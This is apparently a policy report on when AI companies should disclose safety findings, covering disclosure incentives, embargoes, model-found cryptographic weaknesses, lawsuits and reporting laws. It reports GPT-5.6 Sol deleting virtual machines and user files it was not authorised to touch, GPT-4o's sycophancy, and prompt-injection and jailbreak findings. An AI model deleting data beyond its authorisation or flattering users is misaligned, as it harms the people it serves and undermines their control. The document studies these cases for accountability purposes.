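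The Seoul commitments let companies withhold commercially sensitive information. Details about training data and computing are more likely than red-teaming results to reveal how a company built its model. For example, a rival learns little about how to build a model from the fact that 3 attacks in 40 succeed against it. Companies' disclosures follow this pattern. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about training data, computing and how people use their models, but tended to disclose at least some evaluations of capabilities and risks.

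Companies may also worry that a warning may reveal how far ahead they are. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its system has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced systems, so a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory that is ahead has more to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often.

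The chance that a laboratory warns is (b − Kx) ÷ C, where b is its benefit from warning, K is its loss if the rival speeds up, x is the chance that the rival does so, and C is the highest possible cost of preparing the warning. Every cost from zero to C is equally likely. As an invented example, suppose b is 3, C is 12, and K is 4 for a laboratory that is ahead and 2 for one that isn't. Suppose 60% of dangerous findings come from laboratories that are ahead, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it is behind.

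The rival then speeds up after 37.5% of warnings. Laboratories that are ahead warn about 12.5% of the time, and the others about 18.8%. At these rates, a laboratory that warns is equally likely to be ahead or not, so the rival has no reason to speed up more or less often. If a government doubled the benefit of warning, there would be twice as many warnings, and each would be twice as likely to make the rival speed up. The rival would therefore speed up four times as often overall, so a subsidy for safety warnings could intensify the race.

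Some evidence suggests that laboratories react to each other this quickly. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That case involved mathematics, and public records don't show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release plans, so rivalry remains an inferred motive for any particular late finding.

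The concern that a warning could make a rival speed up is also a better explanation for silence than a justification for it. In Ding's model, if a laboratory warns only to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give make everyone safer on balance, even though some make the rival speed up. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel to public warnings can make the rival much less likely to speed up after each public one. This supports telling a regulator privately while deciding what to publish, rather than keeping the finding inside the company.

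### Unfinished investigations

A company that publishes too early may get things wrong. OpenAI had to correct health-test results in the Astra card, and its first notice about Hugging Face was misleading in places. Avoiding such errors is a documented motive for delay, since OpenAI's reporting rules give larger investigations more time.

The best argument for waiting comes from Maple and colleagues, who work with MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Their October 2026 benchmark tested eight open-weight systems with prompts from 11 categories of harm, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. They didn't publish their results for each system in each category because they couldn't yet attach a reliable margin of error. The automated judge made more mistakes than they had aimed for, and they had only 24 original prompts per category. A false report that a named product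 is unusually likely to help people exploit children would seriously wrong its developer and might send users to a worse product.

A company that wants to be accurate usually has to hold back its conclusions, but it seldom has to hide that it is investigating. OpenAI's quick first notice about Hugging Face let others start checking their own systems during the 36 days before the full report. OpenAI had good reason to delay the full report while it was still investigating, but that would not have justified skipping the notice.

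### Contracts with evaluators

Confidentiality agreements can stop an outside evaluator from publishing what it finds. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, warns in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in August 2026) that such agreements may prevent it from following the policy. In that case, it promises to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the contract allows.

Companies let outsiders test unreleased models because the testers sign contracts promising not to leak them. Without these contracts, there would probably be less outside testing. SecureBio still published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra soon after launch, so a period of private testing doesn't have to prevent later publication.

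However, the contract can explain only why the evaluator stays silent. The company, which usually asked for the confidentiality requirement, is free to publish the finding itself or release the evaluator from its promise.

### Unclear categories

Companies often have rules for disclosing security flaws but much vaguer habits for everything else. OpenAI said this was why it kept quiet about the wiki, which it had treated as a research question, so there is at least one documented case.

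The confusion goes beyond OpenAI. Software security has a mature system for reporting flaws, including public identification numbers known as CVEs, but that system lacks precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems. Companies have been slow to fill the gap. In 2016, academics published the first "model extraction" attack, which copies a model by querying it. The first company disclosure policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, in late 2018, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of such policies.

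*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving safety flaws their own numbers, called AI Safety Hazard IDs, alongside CVEs. A system card would list the hazards the developer has fixed. This would make flaws easier to track across documents, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as one flaw when many slightly different prompts produce the same bad behaviour.

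Confusion about categories was a fair excuse when companies first met these problems. It has been a weaker one since September 2026, when OpenAI published rules for misalignment incidents that other companies can copy. It was never a good reason for failing to inform a victim, such as the wiki's moderator.

### Security and the 90-day custom

Security differs from the other reasons because publication itself can hurt the public. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is an information hazard, meaning true information that people can use to do harm. Companies regularly cite security when they withhold details, as OpenAI did with its internal Safeguards Report on Astra. The concern is often sincere, but it is also convenient for companies, because outsiders can't check a claim about danger without seeing the dangerous material.

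Software engineers have dealt with this problem for about three decades through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor, directly or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and commonly waits a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes this process and a stricter version in China, where researchers may not publish details until a fix is available. A vendor there can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by delaying the fix.

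The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues modelled the choice of deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to fix the flaw and short enough to make it hurry. Suppose, for example, that a vendor needs 40 days to fix a flaw but will use all of a longer embargo. Before publication, attackers do 1 unit of damage a day, because few of them have found the flaw on their own. After publication, they do 10 units a day until the fix arrives.

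| Embargo | Damage if few attackers find the flaw (1 a day) | Damage if many do (8 a day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 40 days | 40 | 320 |
| 90 days | 90 | 720 |

In the middle column, a 40-day embargo prevents 90% of the damage, and even a 90-day embargo is far better than immediate publication. In the right-hand column, where many attackers already know the flaw, the 40-day embargo prevents only 20% of the damage, and the 90-day embargo is worse than immediate publication. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves.

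Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is moving conditions towards those in the right-hand column. An embargo works if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor can fix it before they find it, and users can install the fix before attackers work backwards from it to the flaw. AI agents can now find the same flaw cheaply in many places at once. Landolt and colleagues also write that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

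So far, the record from ordinary software is less alarming. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's use in finding software flaws, Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020–2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It fixed flaws credited to an AI system in 16 to 26 days. The review found that the time from disclosure to attack hasn't noticeably shortened. These findings are compatible with Landolt's, since attackers may be able to move faster than they usually do, and the record would not include attacks that nobody detects.

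Even in software, no single disclosure deadline suits every project. Within 90 days, developers fixed 71% of the flaws reported in 2021 by OSS-Fuzz, an automated tester for open-source projects, but only 26% of those reported from 2019 to 2023 by syzbot, which tests operating-system kernels. A 90-day rule would have made most of syzbot's findings public before they were fixed.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws it finds in other organisations' software. It usually publishes only after the vendor explicitly agrees, although it may publish without agreement if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor isn't acting on it. This policy is considerate towards vendors, but it removes the pressure that makes Arora's deadline work.

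Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders access to a new model before everyone else. In their simulation, releasing the model to everyone at once doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off. An attacker needs only a working attack, while a defender must also test the patch and wait for users to install it. A panel of language models estimated the model capabilities used in the simulation, so the exact results are doubtful. But Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

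### Flaws without a clean patch

A conventional software flaw usually has an identifiable cause in the code, so a programmer can change the code, check that the attack no longer works and release the new version. Many flaws in an AI model's behaviour can't be fixed this way. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an e-mail, for example, comes from its training as a whole, not from any single line of code. Retraining may reduce the attack's success rate from 12 in 40 to 3 in 40, as in the invented case earlier, but an attacker can reword the instruction and try again. Retraining may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

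Unlike most software vendors, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because copies of the flawed version are already on other people's computers.

A rule of "publish once it's fixed" can mean never publishing. Until a fix exists, users who knew about the flaw could protect themselves, such as by not connecting the model to their e-mail. For many behavioural flaws, publication helps users more than attackers. For example, exploiting a chatbot's tendency to flatter people who have delusions takes no secret technical knowledge, but a parent who knows about the tendency can intervene.

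Transluce builds this distinction into its policy. It treats a finding as a security vulnerability if nearly everyone would agree it is bad, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. It generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, and for systems already in public use it normally waits no more than 60 days before publishing. They can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a genuine effort. Most other problems, such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), count as behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, considering whether a fix is likely and whether the public would be safer knowing.

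Transluce's policy handles ordinary cases sensibly but has a gap. It lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix and some jailbreaks may not have one. Transluce could withhold those findings under its exception for information that would do more harm than good. That exception has no time limit, so the most dangerous findings may stay secret the longest.

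Maple and colleagues instead publish summary results and restrict the details. The systems in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of ordinary harmful prompts and 18.65% of the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. Readers get an overall grade for each system, the change in its safety under attack, and results for each category of harm pooled across all eight systems. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts, the code and the identities of the attacks private, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. Only authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence.

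This is a better model for companies than an unsupported claim that details are dangerous, because an outsider could in principle check the published figures. So far, though, outside access has included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation, which isn't fully independent. The pooled figures are also of limited use to a business choosing between two systems, because it needs to know how each one handles the particular harm it is worried about. MLCommons intends to publish separate results for most categories of harm once it can give margins of error. For help with weapons of mass destruction, it expects to publish only pooled results, permanently.

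### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

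Anthropic had handled two earlier sets of findings more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so there was little reason to wait.

In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some new codes designed to resist quantum computers. Rumours spread before Anthropic published the work on 30 November, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A new panel of cryptographers reviewed the work and found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks. Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the review, and she points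 out that the panel's website added to the speculation.

The weaknesses announced in December are more serious because they affect cryptography in use. US agencies had already disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had found them, without revealing the details, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes.

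The case for withholding the methods is strong. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can patch them, and organisations will have to replace the affected codes. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought this work forward by years and expect to finish it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A 90-day embargo would end before then. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also supports careful disclosure when people need time to respond. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports caution about publishing but opposes slowing the research, because other countries may make the same discoveries. If she is right, secrecy will work only for a limited time, and the companies should plan for when it ends.

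The public also got useful advice without the dangerous details. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the official US post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, so an organisation knows what to switch to without knowing exactly what is wrong with its current system.

The companies' silence about dates is harder to defend. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but outsiders can't check that without a date of discovery. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, though an adversary might learn something from exact ones about how quickly unreleased models can find such flaws. They could at least have given the month, or had an independent cryptographer confirm the interval between discovery and report. They also didn't say when they would publish the methods. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose, but its interests aren't quite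 the same as the public's, because its intelligence agencies break codes as well as protect them.

Partial disclosure also caused harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The withheld findings were only part of the cause, because the lattice paper and rumours about an unrelated mathematical breakthrough circulated in the same week, and people confused them. The joint statement helped people tell them apart, and a clear statement of what is and isn't affected gives attackers little they can use.

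### When is a delay justified?

A company that withholds a finding should name its reason, set an end date, privately notify the people at risk, and tell the public that it is withholding something. Naming the reason lets outsiders judge whether it fits the delay. An unfinished investigation, for example, may justify delaying the report, but not failing to give notice. The end date stops a temporary embargo from becoming permanent. If nobody knows when a fix will be ready, the company can set a date by which it will either publish or explain why it still can't. Private notice protects the people at risk before the finding is published, and the public statement gives journalists, customers and regulators something to ask about. In Dye's model, firms can stay silent because buyers don't know whether a finding exists, and the public statement removes that uncertainty.

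The conditions are demanding, and even careful organisations don't meet all of them.

| Case | Reason named | End date | Private notice | Public statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | For the methods, but not the dates | No | To the US government | Yes |
| MLCommons results by system and harm | Yes | No, but a stated condition for most categories | To developers and experts | Yes |
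| Security flaw under Transluce's policy | The policy gives general reasons | Normally 60 days for public systems | To the developer, usually not to users | Not required |

Private notice is the hardest condition to meet when millions of people are at risk, because notifying them all would make the information public. In those cases the company can publish advice that people can follow without knowing the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. In rare cases even a public statement may be too dangerous, because attackers who knew that a flaw existed would know where to look. The company should then tell an outside body that can question it, and let that body decide how long the company stays silent.

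Most of the delays in 2025 and 2026 involved no such danger. Google could have announced in early August, without helping an attacker, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a test, that it was withholding the companies' names at their request, and that it would publish a fuller account by the end of the month.

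## What do late findings cost users, business customers and outsiders?

A delay in disclosing a finding harms people only if they, or someone acting for them, would have used the finding in time. Users, business customers and outsiders have very different options, so the same delay can harm one group a lot and another not at all.

A user can pick another model, keep private documents away from it, check its answers or refuse it permission to delete files. A parent can decide whether a child should use a chatbot alone. Most of these choices are easy to make and reverse, so a user who hears about a flaw three weeks late can often still act on the news. By then, though, some users may have suffered harm that can't be undone, such as losing the only copy of a file or following bad advice in a medical emergency.

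A downstream deployer makes decisions that are harder to reverse. It chooses a model, connects it to its own systems, and decides which actions need a person's approval. In the invented e-mail case, the model went on sale on 21 April, and on 12 May the company disclosed that 3 in 40 hidden instructions still worked. Suppose a travel agency connected the model to its bookings mailbox on 1 May. If it had known about the finding, it could have let the model draft replies but not send them. After 12 May it has to redesign a running service and work out whether anyone has stolen its customers' data. Those customers depend on the agency to read the system card, since they may not know which model answers their e-mails.

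Outsiders never chose the model, and a general finding usually doesn't help them. Hugging Face and the moderator of the German wiki needed someone to tell them whose models were on their servers and pages. Some outsiders couldn't have protected themselves however much they knew. Florida alleges that minutes before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman asked ChatGPT how to operate his handgun. Reading a system card would not have made anyone on campus safer. A finding about how a chatbot answers such questions protects bystanders only if the company, a regulator or the police act on it.

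### How many failures does a lag cover?

Suppose people have one million conversations a day with a new model, and one in 10,000 goes wrong in a way the company already knows about. That makes 100 failures a day. If the safety report comes out 22 days after release, as the first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the lag covers 2,200 failures. If publication on release day would have prevented a fifth of them, the delay cost 440 failures:

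1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 22 × 1/5 = 440

The failure rate is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies from the new model GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. To make the forecast, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. If each reply carries that risk independently, a conversation with five replies has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of containing at least one violation. A million conversations a day is a modest figure, given that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

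The weak point in this estimate is the one-fifth share, which is purely an assumption. The delay leads to 22 failures if the share is 1% and 1,100 if it is 50%. The true share must vary widely with the flaw and with how many people hear about it.

The failure rate has to come from ordinary use. Red-teamers pick prompts likely to cause trouble, so their rates can be hundreds of times higher. Putting the 67% from Meta's chatbot tests into this formula would give a meaningless estimate of 14.7 million failures in 22 days.

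The sum also ignores what people would use instead. OpenAI forecast that Sol would break its content rules about as often, on average, as GPT-5.5, the model before it. A warning that sent users back to GPT-5.5 would therefore have prevented few failures overall, and it could have made some kinds more common:

| Type of bad reply | GPT-5.5, per million replies | GPT-5.6 Sol, per million replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
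| Prohibited sexual content | 500 | 700 |
| Prohibited mental-health responses | 300 | 200 |

A parent worried about sexual content had some reason to prefer the older model, while someone in a mental-health crisis had some reason to prefer the newer one. The forecasts behind these preferences came from an imperfect grader, and OpenAI made them before adding the product's other safeguards. Still, they show why a single count of failures is a poor guide to what anyone should do.

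Publication can also enable misuse. In the example, it prevents 20 failures a day. If attackers use what they learn from it to cause 20 extra failures a day, the benefit disappears. If each attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary failure, two extra attacks a day are enough. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the failure rate without the method.

The count also gives a rude reply the same weight as encouragement to commit suicide. It assumes that failures are spread evenly across users, although a person with delusions might have dozens of bad conversations in a week. It leaves out the useful work that people lose if a warning scares them away from a model that would have served them well. It also assumes the company knew about the flaw on release day, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

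### What OpenAI's testers noticed in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had a hint of a problem before it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while, but none of its checks before launch measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

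The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day. It published the detailed account on 2 May, a week after the rollout finished.

Publishing the testers' reaction on 24 April probably wouldn't have helped many people. Users couldn't have learned what to watch for or avoid from a statement that some staff thought the tone was slightly off. OpenAI could have protected everybody by delaying the update until someone worked out what the testers were noticing.

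OpenAI did make a more ordinary disclosure mistake. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update proactively, and its release notes had too little detail. A user whose chatbot had started praising every idea had little reason to suspect that the model had changed. Flattery is also harder for users to recognize as a flaw because it is pleasant, and the people in the trial had liked it. A plain notice that the new version was more agreeable would therefore have been more useful than a notice about a flaw users could see for themselves.

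OpenAI promised afterwards to explain known limitations even for small updates. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The second promise should protect more people because it doesn't depend on anybody reading those explanations.

### Meta's chatbots

The evidence of prior knowledge is firmer in New Mexico's case against Meta, because the failure rates came from Meta's own red-teaming. But Meta hadn't released the chatbot in the tests that Axios reported, so withholding the results didn't harm its would-be users.

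The results could still have mattered to parents whose children were using Meta's existing chatbots. But one product's failure rate doesn't show that another has the same flaw, so the extent of any harm from the delay is unknown.

An earlier disclosure concerned chatbots that children could already use. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and 11 other AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta didn't need red-teaming to discover this because it was a written policy.

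EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says that Meta changed the rules only after several news outlets had reported on such conversations. If so, the publicity protected even children whose parents never saw the reports. A company that expects embarrassment may fix a flaw for everyone, but the sum above includes only the failures that readers avoid.

In Meta's defence, its lawyer told a New Mexico jury in February 2026 that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026). The jury still found against Meta. The argument and the verdict concerned its social media platforms, but general warnings about chatbots have the same problem. Some harmful content gets through on every product, so a warning to that effect doesn't help a parent choose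 between them. A failure rate or an example of what got through might help.

### What the states say OpenAI knew

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) covers one California filed in November. No court has yet ruled on whether the accusations in these suits are true.

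The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's harms outweigh its benefits and that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" can reasonably avoid them, because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. This argument is sensible for consumers, since a warning might have led some of them to use the product differently. It is weaker for bystanders, who couldn't have avoided the harm even if OpenAI had published everything.

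The most specific allegation about OpenAI's knowledge concerns the original GPT-4o. Florida says OpenAI evaluated the model for one week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state adds that OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". If this is true, the main problem was missing findings rather than late ones, because OpenAI couldn't have published the results of tests its staff never had time to run.

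Florida and OpenAI also disagree about whether the sycophancy was intentional. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed it to draw users into longer conversations. OpenAI says the sycophancy in its April 2025 update was an unintended result of combining several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In Florida's version, OpenAI would have hidden an intention to manipulate users, whereas in OpenAI's version, the company misread its own tests and would have had little to hide until it understood them.

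The eight states that sued in October make broader allegations. They say OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, rushed from one release to the next with too little testing, and should have known about the dangers because whistleblowers and other insiders had pointed them out, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states call the harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately.

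"Should have known" is easier to prove than "knew", but proving it reveals less about delay. To show that a late finding hurt someone, a state would need to identify the finding, establish when OpenAI had it, and explain what the victim or someone else would have done with it. Much of Florida's complaint instead relies on news reports, academic studies and private lawsuits, which are evidence of harm but rarely show what OpenAI's testers had seen.

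That may change. In June 2026 state attorneys general demanded internal documents from OpenAI, including some on the safety of minors (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). OpenAI confirmed it was working with them. If the documents include test results from before particular releases, they could show what the company knew and when, as Meta's documents did in New Mexico.

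OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to a statement printed in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states answer that it's far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

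### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI warned people about GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release, but some of them still lost files. It gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. The warning appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) 13 days before the general release, so the disclosure was not late relative to that date.

OpenAI also put the warning at the top of the July card, among the six most important points. It said Sol had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it called the absolute rates low. Further down, it explained that Sol tends to assume an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI graded misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4 and found that Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. That level covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect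 and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

The card describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and force-deleted working folders. It later wrote that it might have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model during coding, especially on long tasks.

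In a more reassuring part of the card, OpenAI reported that Sol "remains strong" in a test of whether models accidentally overwrite users' data. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing the task without causing any. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. A developer who read only this test's results could easily have missed how much supervision the model needed.

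By 15 July three developers had described losses, which Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collected:

- Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he hadn't asked for and started deleting files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.
- Bruno Lemos said that it ran destructive tests on a live database and emptied the tables.
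- Matt Shumer said that it deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He acknowledged that he had given it full access to the computer.

The next day, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports", in a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog. Most often, users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, full access without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. Sol would try to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then mistakenly delete the real home folder.

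This explanation was much more useful than the original warning. Supervising the agent is reasonable advice, but people use an agent largely so that they don't have to watch the work. Leaving the sandbox on and keeping backups takes a few minutes. OpenAI may not have known about the home-folder mistake before July, so it may have had no finding to publish. But it already knew that Sol deleted things without permission, and it could have put the advice about the sandbox and backups next to the examples.

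The developers bear some responsibility too, at least where they had switched off protections. These cases can't show that the warning was useless, because a developer who read the card, kept the sandbox on and lost nothing had no reason to post about it. Without knowing how many such developers there were, nobody can say what share of the losses the warning prevented.

Users also still needed a warning after the news coverage had faded. When OpenAI updated Sol in ordinary ChatGPT on 6 August, Codex users still had the July version. OpenAI could have made Codex safer without changing the model, but a developer who started using Sol there that week still needed to know how it behaved.

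### Who reads safety reports?

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that few ordinary users read safety reports in full. Even a reviewer who wrote at length about Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 skipped parts of it. OpenAI presented results for coding, biology and cybersecurity in its announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview, but readers who wanted further safety evaluations had to search the system card, a long technical document.

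Specialists read the cards and pass on what they find. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* highlighted OpenAI's finding that Sol was better than its predecessor at shaping its own reasoning when told to, which could make misbehaviour harder to detect. Ticong retold the story of the virtual machines in eWeek, but only after developers had lost their files. Lawyers read companies' disclosures too, and the states that sued in October cited OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

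Most people will therefore learn of a finding second-hand, if at all. This makes the model card's publication date more important in one way, since a journalist reviewing a model on launch day can't report on a card that doesn't exist yet. When the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, Fortune could report its absence, but not what Google had found. Even a promptly published finding may go unreported, because journalists and reviewers have to notice the relevant page among hundreds and may pick a different one.

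Businesses that deploy a model have the best reason to read the whole card, and the staff to do it, but it can't replace their own tests. OpenAI cautioned that its results on Sol's misbehaviour came from simulated use inside the company and didn't directly measure how safe the model would be elsewhere. A hospital or a bank will give a model different tasks, permissions and data. The card is most useful for helping such a business decide what to test. After reading about the virtual machines, for example, an engineer could set up a copy of the business's database, give Sol an instruction with a wrong name in it, and see what it deletes.

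### Warnings or fixes?

A fix protects even people who never read a warning, so a good fix usually prevents more harm than a warning does. Suppose the company in the earlier calculation can remove 90% of the failures with a fix. The table shows how many failures remain over the first 22 days if publication prevents a fifth of those that would otherwise occur.

| Company's action | Failures in 22 days |
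| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2,200 |
| Publishes on release day | 1,760 |
| Fixes the flaw after 5 days | 670 |
| Does both | 536 |

Even a fix that took 17 days would do slightly better than publication alone. In the GPT-4o case, for example, OpenAI's change to the model's instructions reached users within three days of the start of the rollout, faster than any warning could have reached as many people.

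The comparison is less favourable to fixes when the flaw has no clean patch, or when the company doesn't notice the flaw or doesn't want to fix it. Publication can give the company a reason to act, as it may have done with Meta's rules for conversations with children, and it lets outsiders check whether the fix works. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, said that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers didn't work as intended, according to Fortune. OpenAI had already announced the fix, so parents who trusted the announcement needed to hear about its failings more than about the original flaw.

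Quietly fixing a flaw also doesn't help the people it has already harmed. If a model leaked a customer's order history in March and the company corrected the flaw in April, the customer still needs to know that a stranger has the data. Similarly, a deployer needs to know that its records may contain mistakes that an earlier version made.

When a warning is the only protection, where it appears matters at least as much as when it is published. Sol's tendency to delete things was most dangerous to developers who gave it full access. Nearly all of them would see a warning placed on the screen where they turn that setting on, just before they decide whether to do so. Ticong recommends going further and requiring separate approval before a model deletes files or resets a database. Sol would then have had to ask Shumer before deleting his files, even if he had never opened the system card.

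## What does the law require companies to report, and can regulators enforce it?

The White House and Seoul pledges set no deadline for a safety report. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the developer of a frontier model to publish one by the time it deploys the model. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027, while the European Union requires companies to report mainly to a regulator. Legislators wrote these laws with catastrophes in mind, so most ordinary red-teaming findings and most of the testing incidents of 2026 fall outside them.

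The state rules in the table come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, which covers severe risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
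| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety report | On the company's website by deployment | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Full report to the EU's AI Office by market release, or up to 15 business days later |
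| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months | Same | Same | Part of the full report |
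| What becomes public | Safety framework, safety report, anonymised yearly incident summary | Same, with the first summary due in 2028 | Same, plus a redacted audit report; first incident summary due by 2029 | Summaries of the framework and report, where "necessary" |
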